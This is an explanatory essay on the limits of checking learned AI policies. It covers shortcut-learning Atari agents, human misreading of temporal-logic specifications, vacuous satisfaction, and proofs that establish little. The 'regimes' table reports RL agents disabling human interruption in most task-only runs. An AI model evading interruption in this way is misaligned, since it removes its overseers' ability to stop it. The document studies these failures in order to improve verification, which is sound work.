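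Against the motionless opponent, five of the six agents went from winning by 5 to 20 points to losing by 13 to 18. The sixth, trained with an algorithm called IMPALA, still won, by 6 points instead of 9, so the shortcut is common but not inevitable. Blüml and colleagues suggest several possible reasons for IMPALA's result but do not test them.

The researchers also asked more than 120 people to practise one of 15 games and then play an altered version. People's scores rose in 13 of the games, so most of the alterations had not made the games harder. The agents' scores fell sharply in most of the altered games, and even IMPALA lost more than half its score in ten of them. In Kangaroo, they removed the monkeys and the falling coconuts, which left the way to the joey safe. A PPO-trained agent's score fell from 13,525 to 0.

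Blüml and colleagues argue that only altering the game can clearly expose such shortcuts in a neural network. Someone still has to think of the right alteration, and in Pong the idea came from reading the tree.

### When a search finds nothing

Researchers had trained agents on Pong for about a decade before anyone reported this fault. Many people had watched these agents play, and the agents' high scores gave them no reason to suspect a problem. When people find no faults in an agent, they may therefore just not have looked in the right way.

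Suppose that half of all agents have a serious fault, and that a reviewer finds it in 60 per cent of the faulty ones and never raises a false alarm. After a clean review, the probability that the agent is faulty is

0.5 × 0.4 / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5) ≈ 0.29

A second reviewer who also finds nothing would lower this to 14 per cent, but only if the two miss faults independently. If both miss the same kinds of fault, it stays at 29 per cent. The Space Invaders study suggests that reviewers can miss the same fault, since none of the 30 people who watched the same videos identified the missing ship.

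The 60 per cent in this example matches the share of people in that study who named the fault after seeing the generated images. It is probably too high for ordinary reviews, because those participants knew there was a fault and it affected every decision the agent made.

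## Capture the flag: how well people judge a specification

Automated verification doesn't depend on anyone noticing a fault in an agent's behaviour, but someone still has to judge whether the specification rules out everything it should. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory tested how well people make that judgement.

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, asked 62 adults to judge specifications for a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue player has to reach a flag and return home while avoiding red players, who never move. Each specification was an STL formula that restricted blue's plans. Participants saw the starting positions and the specification, then chose one of three answers:

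- The specification is valid, because every plan that satisfies it wins.
- It is invalid, because no plan can satisfy it.
- It is invalid, because a plan can satisfy it and still lose.

After a short introduction with practice questions, each participant judged 30 cases, drawn at random from a set of 60, and rated their confidence in each answer. The specifications contained 17 to 49 symbols and appeared as formulas, indented English text or decision trees. Participants earned 67 cents for each correct answer.

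### A specification that allows a losing plan

A smaller invented case shows what makes the task hard. The board has five columns and three rows. Blue starts at home in the bottom left corner, the flag is in the bottom right corner, and a red guard stands halfway between them. At each step, blue moves to a neighbouring square or stays put. It has to fetch the flag and get home within 16 steps without entering the guard's square. Someone proposes this specification:

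F[0,8] flag ∧ F[9,16] home ∧ G[0,8] ¬guard

The formula requires blue to reach the flag by step 8, be at home at some point between steps 9 and 16, and keep off the guard's square up to step 8. One obvious plan, walking around the guard through the middle row and returning the same way, takes 12 steps, satisfies the formula and wins. But the ban on the guard's square ends at step 8, when blue may still be on its way home.

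| Step | Blue's plan |
|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | Walk around the guard and take the flag |
| 7 | Move one square towards home along the bottom row |
| 8 | Wait beside the guard |
| 9 | Enter the guard's square, which loses the game |
| 10 and 11 | Continue home |

This plan also satisfies the formula, so the specification is invalid.

A model checker can find such a plan by testing whether the specification implies a win. The board allows about four billion plans of 16 steps, but the tool only needs to track the step, blue's square and three yes-or-no facts: whether blue reached the flag by step 8, whether it has been home since step 9, and whether it has ever entered the guard's square. There are at most 17 × 15 × 8 = 2,040 combinations of these. Starting from blue's first position, the tool works out which combinations can follow. If it reaches step 16 with all three facts true, it traces the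 steps back and returns them as a counterexample. Changing the last part of the formula to G[0,16] ¬guard repairs the specification, and the search then finds no losing plan.

The tool described in POSTECH's *SMT-Based Model Checking for Signal Temporal Logic* can check STL properties of systems that move continuously, up to given bounds.

The check works only if someone also writes "win" as a formula. This is easy in a game, but winning stood in for aims that are harder to define, such as completing a task safely. If developers could write down the whole aim, they could use it as the specification and wouldn't need anyone to judge a different one.

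### Approving too much

Participants answered 45 per cent of the cases correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing would give 33 per cent. Half of the 60 specifications were valid, so someone who always answered "valid" would do better than the average participant, with 50 per cent correct on average.

Participants tended to approve specifications. They were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed blue to lose, and both effects were large. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. In the invented case, someone doing this would have stopped at the 12-step plan.

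Approving a bad specification is worse for safety than wasting time by rejecting a good one, because it can let a dangerous policy through.

Participants' confidence was almost no help in telling right answers from wrong ones. They were more confident when they were right, but by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. The 13 who said they knew formal methods, the mathematical techniques behind model checking, were very confident whether they were right or wrong. Participants more familiar with formal methods tended to score higher, but the correlation was only 0.28.

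The format made no detectable difference to accuracy, although participants tended to prefer the English text. The text version translated all the symbols but still left readers to work out which plans the rules allowed, so unfamiliar symbols can't have been the only difficulty.

Other ways of wording a specification may help more. Property specification patterns are ready-made phrases for common requirements, such as "a response always follows a request", that hide the underlying formula. *On the Understandability of Temporal Properties* (Czepa and Zdun, 2020) reports two experiments with 216 participants, who understood these patterns better than LTL. Czepa, Amiri and colleagues asked 215 participants to write specifications and found that those written with patterns were more often correct. Participants in these studies did not judge whether a specification guaranteed a safe outcome.

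### Does showing one's work help?

People might notice more about a specification if they have to produce example plans. *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 55 people, who each judged ten specifications as valid or invalid. In this version of the game, Blue had to reach a target within 30 steps without coming within one square of a red player.

Two groups had to support their answers with plans. To answer "valid", they drew three plans that satisfied the specification and won. To answer "invalid", they drew one plan that satisfied it but lost. For one of these groups, a program rejected any plan that broke the specification.

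| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No plans required | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Plans required, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Plans required, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

Overall accuracy was 65 per cent. Guessing between the two possible answers would give 50 per cent, so this doesn't show that people did better than in the first experiment. The differences between the groups could easily be due to chance, but with only about 15 people per group in the analysis, the experiment could have missed a useful effect. The results are compatible with anything from a loss of about 6 percentage points to a gain of about 16 from drawing plans with feedback.

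One losing plan proves that a specification is invalid, but three winning plans don't rule out a losing one among the millions of others it may allow. When a specification was invalid, people who wrongly approved it were more likely than those who answered correctly to have drawn plans that satisfied it. They understood the formula well enough to follow it but had not found a plan that satisfied it and still lost.

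One participant used a better strategy, imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. A falsification program does something similar when it steers a simulation towards failure.

Hurley and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between valid and invalid specifications. The strong bias towards approval in the first experiment may therefore depend on the set-up, for example on offering three possible answers.

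### Common misreadings of temporal logic

*Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) studies mistakes that begin with a single LTL operator. The work started after a talk on robot planning in which the speaker's introduction to LTL contained an error that neither the speaker nor the rest of the audience noticed. The team asked students and researchers to translate formulas into English and English into formulas.

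| Group | Wrong when reading a formula | Wrong when writing one |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students, 2021 | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers who had used or studied LTL | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, 2022 | 24% | 47% |

Writing formulas was harder than reading them for every group. In a later study, *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues found that even researchers at a specialist symposium got 34 per cent of their written formulas wrong, though some were working under time pressure.

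The following examples apply four of the recorded misreadings to a robot.

| Formula | What people take it to mean | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| obstacle → ¬forward | Never drive forward when there is an obstacle | The rule applies only to the first moment, because G is missing |
| docked U charged | Stay docked until charged, which may never happen | The robot must eventually be charged |
| docked U charged | The robot must leave the dock once it is charged | It may leave or stay |
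| F (alarm ∧ X G ¬alarm) | The alarm sounds exactly once | The alarm eventually stops for good, but may sound many times before that |

Fourteen people, including researchers, made the last mistake. A correct formula is ¬alarm U (alarm ∧ X G ¬alarm), which also rules out any alarm before the single permitted one.

The missing "always" is common among learners too. *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) reports that 254 users of its online tutor answered 2,261 questions and got 23 per cent wrong. Mistakes about an unstated "always" made up 29 per cent of the wrong answers, more than any other kind.

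### Claims that nobody had tested

Many papers recommend temporal logic because people can supposedly understand it. Siu and colleagues searched for papers from 2012 to 2022 that made such claims and found 25. None tested its claim on anyone other than its own authors. Three cited relevant research from the social sciences, but none used that research to design its method.

Explanations of AI systems in general are also rarely tested on people. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) searched 18,254 papers and found that 128, or 0.7 per cent, had tested an explanation on people. The true number is probably higher, because the search looked for signs of human testing only in titles and abstracts. Even if it missed nine out of ten such studies, the share would be only 7 per cent.

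### How far the results apply

Both capture-the-flag experiments took place in a single session, and most participants were new to temporal logic. Professional reviewers would have more training and time, software to help them, and knowledge of the system they were reviewing. But they would rarely have a rule as clear as "reach the flag and get home", and their specifications could be much longer. The experiments show that a precise formula can still be hard to judge, but we can't use them to predict how often a trained engineer would get it wrong.

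Participants also judged specifications, not trained policies. An invalid specification permits at least one losing plan, but a policy that satisfies it may never choose that plan, so the 45 per cent figure does not estimate how often people would approve an unsafe policy. It also does not measure how well people read a policy written as a decision tree, because the trees in the experiment described constraints that many different plans could satisfy.

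### What a misread formula does to a check

The effect on verification depends on the direction of the mistake. If a formula demands more than its author intended, the verifier will often return a counterexample that looks harmless, and the author can find the error by asking why it counts as a failure. If the formula demands less, the verifier may report that it holds and give the author nothing to examine. The rule about obstacles without G is of this kind. A policy that brakes at the first moment and later drives into a wall would pass. A reader inclined to approve specifications is unlikely to catch the error beforehand. (A formula can also demand too little when everyone reads it correctly.)

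Developers increasingly use language models to translate requirements into temporal logic, according to the survey *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026). People then do less of the writing, where Greenman and colleagues found the most errors, but someone still has to check the translation. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026), which covers a robot planner that works from translated instructions, also relies on inspection to establish whether the translation expresses the intended task.

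Manual inspection has the same problem if reviewers compare a policy with a written formula, because they can misread the formula and also overlook faults in the policy. But reviewers who watch the agent can still object to a crash that the formula permits.

Some tools therefore show people examples of the behaviour a formula describes. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes STL Debugger, which shows example signals for a formula so that its author can compare them with what they meant. The researchers found it useful for their own formulas, despite their background in logic. Prasad and colleagues' tutor shows learners a run on which their answer and the correct formula differ.

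Hurley and colleagues suggest automatically generating varied runs that only just satisfy a specification, which STL robustness makes possible. In the capture-the-flag example, a reviewer who saw blue walk into the guard at step 9 could reject the specification without working through its logic. The team has not yet tested whether such examples make people's judgements more accurate.

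## FrozenLake: specifications satisfied without being exercised

The capture-the-flag formula allowed a losing plan because it required too little. Even a well-chosen formula can mislead if a policy satisfies it vacuously, meaning that the policy never enters the situation the formula covers. In *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, Bacchiani (2026) measured vacuous satisfaction in learned policies, using tasks small enough that every probability can be calculated exactly.

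### Two routes to the same goal

The main example is a version of FrozenLake in which the ice is not slippery, so each move has only one possible result. One square has the label "act" and another the label "reset". An agent that enters "act" must visit "reset" afterwards, much as someone who switches on a machine must later switch it off:

F goal ∧ G ¬hole ∧ G (act → F reset)

One eight-move route to the goal passes through "act" and then "reset". Another eight-move route avoids "act" altogether. Both satisfy the formula with probability 1 and earn the same reward, so the two figures researchers usually report are identical for both routes. A run along the second route gives no evidence of whether the agent would visit "reset" when required to.

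Hardware and software engineers have known about this problem, called vacuity, for decades. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) traces the first formal definition to 1994. That definition covered rules of the form "whenever p, then q" in models where p cannot happen. According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), commercial model checkers now routinely check for vacuity after a property passes. These tools examine a fixed model, whereas Bacchiani examines the successful runs of a trained policy.

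### Making "reset" impossible

The test for a single run has three steps:

1. Take a run that satisfies the formula.
2. Replace "reset" in the formula with "false", as if no agent could ever reset. "If act, then false" means the same as "not act", so the formula becomes F goal ∧ G ¬hole ∧ G ¬act.
3. Check the same run against this stricter formula. If the run still passes, "reset" played no part in its success.

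The route that avoids "act" passes without exercising the reset clause. The other route fails because entering "act" requires a later visit to "reset".

A policy's vacuity score is the share of its successful runs that pass the stricter formula. Every run that satisfies the stricter formula also satisfies the original, so the score is a ratio of two probabilities, both of which a model checker can calculate:

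V = P(stricter formula) / P(original formula)

Suppose a policy sometimes chooses actions at random, and satisfies the original formula in 90 per cent of runs and the stricter one in 63 per cent. Its score is 0.63 / 0.9 = 0.7, so 70 per cent of its successes give no evidence about resetting. A policy that never satisfies the original formula has no score.

The test works for conditional rules but not for plain prohibitions. It makes G ¬hole stricter by replacing "hole" with "true". No run can satisfy the resulting formula, so the score is always 0, even for a policy that never comes near a hole. Bacchiani uses such results only as sanity checks.

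### Did the policy have a choice?

A high score may result from the map rather than the policy. The environmental floor is the lowest score that any policy can have while satisfying the formula with at least a chosen probability. On this map the floor is 0, because the route through "act" and "reset" exists. If a wall surrounded the "act" square, every successful policy would score 1, so the floor would be 1. Subtracting the floor from a policy's score gives 1 for a policy that avoids "act" on the open map and 0 for the same policy on the walled map, where it cannot reach "act".

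Bacchiani then tested whether the reward used in training affects the score by training 50 policies with Q-learning on each of three rewards. The first reward was for the task alone, the second came only at the end of a run that satisfied the formula, and the third added points along the way for getting closer to satisfying it. The "excess" in the table is a policy's score minus the average score of other policies with similar success and reward.

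| Reward in training | Average excess | 95% interval | Satisfying policies that avoid "act" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | −0.073 | −0.190 to 0.033 | 28 of 49 |
| Formula, at the end only | +0.237 | 0.145 to 0.325 | 44 of 50 |
| Formula, with points along the way | −0.165 | −0.270 to −0.060 | 24 of 50 |

The counts in the last column follow from the averages, because without slipping each policy either always enters "act" or never does. The end-only reward may favour avoiding "act" because an agent that enters it by chance early in training must also find "reset" before it can get any reward.

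The reward for the task-only policies ignored the formula, yet 49 of 50 satisfied it. Of those 49, 21 entered "act" and later "reset", presumably because "reset" happened to lie on their way to the goal. A low vacuity score therefore shows that a run exercised the clause, but not that the policy learned the rule.

The finding about rewards also comes from this one map. Bacchiani repeated the experiment with different reward sizes and learning settings, and with a second learning algorithm, but none of the other tasks showed the same effect.

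### Six explanations for a result

Those other tasks illustrate different reasons why a policy satisfies or fails a specification. Bacchiani sorts them into six categories, called regimes.

| Regime | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Matched excess | Equally successful policies differ in whether they exercise a clause, depending on the reward | FrozenLake |
| Invariance | The clause plays the same part whatever the reward | No taxi policy ever triggered the maintenance rule |
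| Attenuation | The part it plays varies, but not because of the reward | Office robots fetched coffee and mail in either order, leaving each order unexercised in about half of cases |
| Trade-off | The task reward conflicts with the formula | In 47 of 50 cases, agents trained for the task alone pressed a button that disables human interruption; agents trained on the formula never did |
| Learnability split | Only some rewards lead to a satisfying policy | On a grid with bombs, 28 of 28 policies succeeded with points along the way and 0 of 28 with either other reward |
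| Ablation hazard | Removing the clause and retraining is not a valid test | 173 published specifications |

The taxi result is weaker than the word "invariance" implies. It comes from five training runs per reward, and uniform results count as invariance under the definition even when no floor has been calculated. If all fifteen policies avoid a trigger, that does not prove that the map forces them to.

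### Why removing the clause may prove nothing

Bacchiani proves that deleting the reset clause, retraining and comparing the policies can fail to show whether the clause influenced training. Every run that satisfies the full formula also satisfies the shorter one, F goal ∧ G ¬hole, so a policy that satisfies the full formula with probability 1 also satisfies the shorter one with probability 1. No policy can do better, so such a policy is optimal under both objectives.

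The proof also applies to the reward that gives points along the way. In these experiments, that reward averages c + k · P(formula), where c and k are constants and k is positive, so the same policies are optimal.

In FrozenLake, both eight-move routes are best with or without the reset clause, so two training runs that end on different routes may differ only in how they settled the tie. Many runs can still be informative. The two rewards based on the formula have exactly the same best policies, but 50 runs with each showed a clear difference between the rewards in which of these policies the agents learned.

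The usual way of weakening a formula has another flaw. Replacing "reset" with "true" cancels the reset clause, and so does replacing "act" with "false". Both changes leave the same formula, so retraining cannot show which part mattered. Bacchiani calls this a collision and looked for it in 173 published specifications, 149 from a project called DeepLTL and 24 from work on reward machines. They contain 4,526 places where someone could weaken a formula:

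- 3,482 places (77 per cent) had collisions.
- In 1,297 (29 per cent), no run could satisfy the formula without the part in question. Some of these also had collisions.
- Only 631 (14 per cent) passed this screening.

The audit involved no training, so it does not show how often policies satisfy these specifications vacuously.

A better experiment uses objectives that contradict each other. Bacchiani trained 50 agents to visit "act" and 50 to avoid it. Every agent met its objective, and the squares the two groups visited differed far more than chance would explain (a statistical distance of 0.618, against a threshold of 0.026). This is unsurprising, but it confirms that the method can detect an influence on training.

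### When vacuous satisfaction is harmless

Ben-David, Copty and colleagues note in *Vacuity in practice* that engineers do not regard every vacuous result as a problem. Consider the rule "if the robot touches a person, it must stop at once". A robot that never touches anyone satisfies this vacuously, which is the best possible outcome. Bacchiani recommends preferring the policy that exercises a clause when two policies are otherwise equal. That would be bad advice for this rule, because it favours a robot that touches people. Bacchiani's other suggestion, tests that force the trigger, is safer. For example, a simulation can start with the robot already touching someone to check whether it stops.

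Whether vacuity matters depends largely on what can cause the trigger. If only the agent's own actions can cause it, and a proof shows that the policy never takes them, the missing response does little harm, as in FrozenLake without slipping. On slippery ice, an agent could slide onto "act" by accident and face a situation it rarely met in training.

Many rules are triggered by something outside the policy. Suppose a sepsis policy must give vasopressors whenever a patient's blood pressure falls below 55. If no test patient's pressure ever falls that low, the policy passes without being tested on the patients the rule is for.

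### Requirements that compare runs

A vacuity check examines the clauses in a specification, so it can't detect a missing one. Some requirements are missing because ordinary temporal logic cannot express them. An LTL formula is true or false of a single run, and a policy satisfies the formula if it is true of every run. Wayne (2026), in *What TLA+ can and can't check*, gives the example of a phone that must never use more power in energy-saving mode than in normal mode for the same sequence of actions. Detecting a violation requires comparing two runs, one in each mode. Requirements of this kind are called hyperproperties.

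For a dosing policy, a hospital might require that a patient's insurer has no effect on the dose. Take two patients who are identical except for their insurer, and three policies:

| Policy | Dose with insurer A | Dose with insurer B | Treats both alike? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 ml | 500 ml | yes |
| 2 | 250 ml | 250 ml | yes |
| 3 | 500 ml | 250 ml | no |

Any LTL formula for this requirement must accept policies 1 and 2, so it must permit both doses for both patients. It therefore also permits every run of policy 3, and so accepts a policy that discriminates.

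Wayne mentions a workaround called self-composition, which puts two copies of the system into one model so that a formula can compare them. For a single decision, a neural network verifier could do something similar by giving two copies of the policy the same inputs except for the insurer and searching for a case where the doses differ. Checking the rule that the opponent's position must never affect a Pong agent's action also requires such a comparison.

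LTL cannot state that something is possible, for example that a robot could still get back to its charger, because an LTL formula is evaluated on a single run, which doesn't include the alternatives. PCTL can express the charger property for a given policy as P>0 [ F charger ].

Other requirements have no agreed formal definition. Wayne points out that nobody can prove an app recognizes birds without first formally defining a bird. The requirement that a colonoscopy be painless would be just as hard to define.

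### Reading runs for what is missing

A reviewer can find both unexercised clauses and missing requirements in recorded runs. The following invented runs from FrozenLake all satisfy the formula:

| Labels in order | What a reviewer might ask |
|---|---|
| goal | What would the agent do after "act"? |
| act, reset, goal | Does the agent seek out "reset", or does it just pass it on the way? |
| act, act, act, reset, goal | Is one reset enough for three activations? |
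| act, 40 other steps, reset, goal | Should there be a deadline? |

The last two questions concern requirements that the author may want but the formula leaves out. G (act → X (¬act U reset)) requires a reset after every activation, and G (act → F≤5 reset) sets a five-step deadline. The test described above would not find either gap, because these runs exercise the reset clause and so neither gap is a vacuity problem.

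The run that only reaches the goal is the easiest to overlook, because nothing unusual happens in it. A program can flag such runs with a method from *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016). The method applies to STL rules such as G[0,5] (request → F[0,10] answer), which requires an answer within ten seconds of any request made in the first five seconds. The program also checks each recording against G[0,5] ¬request. A recording that satisfies this second formula contains no request in the first five seconds, so it satisfies the rule only vacuously.

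A reviewer could then see how many runs triggered each clause. If none of 1,000 independent runs triggers a clause, the probability of triggering it could still be up to about 0.3 per cent. With a model of the task, P=? [ F act ] gives the exact probability.

### Cheaper proofs, same choice of property

Choosing the right property is becoming a larger share of the work because proofs are getting easier to produce, at least for ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company's language model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Such work used to take experts years; according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), this project took a few weeks. The proofs show that 239 test programs for these libraries exit normally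 on every input under 64 MB, assuming a model of the computer is accurate, but they do not show that the libraries compute the right results.

The team could take its property from existing tests, which already checked for crashes. Almost every program should avoid crashing, so the same requirement suits all the libraries. Learned policies have no such universal requirement, so policies for a blood bank, an endoscope and an aircraft each need their own.

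A proof can establish almost nothing if the property is carelessly specified. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a language model that had to formalize the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). The model declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the false claim became provable. An agent that never enters "act" satisfies the reset clause for the same reason.

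Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, measured how little some proofs of AI-written programs establish. In one set of simple coding tasks, a verifier accepted 99.1 per cent of the programs, but 94.7 per cent of those contained no formal statement of what the result should be. For these, the verifier had confirmed only more basic facts, such as that the program eventually stops. Only 1.9 per cent had a proof tied to a separately written specification. The others may still have been correct, but their proofs did not show it. A second system tied every proof to such a specification, yet between 11 and 15 per cent of its proved programs failed hidden tests, possibly because some specifications left out part of the task.

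Keles (2026) argues in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people should say which properties of software they verified instead of calling it "formally verified". The same advice would suit learned policies, such as the endoscope policies described as "completely safe".

All this evidence about cost concerns code, not learned policies. Much of the expense of verifying code was paying experts to write the proofs, and language models can now do that work. Checking a neural network is already automatic and mainly takes computing time, which may not fall in the same way.
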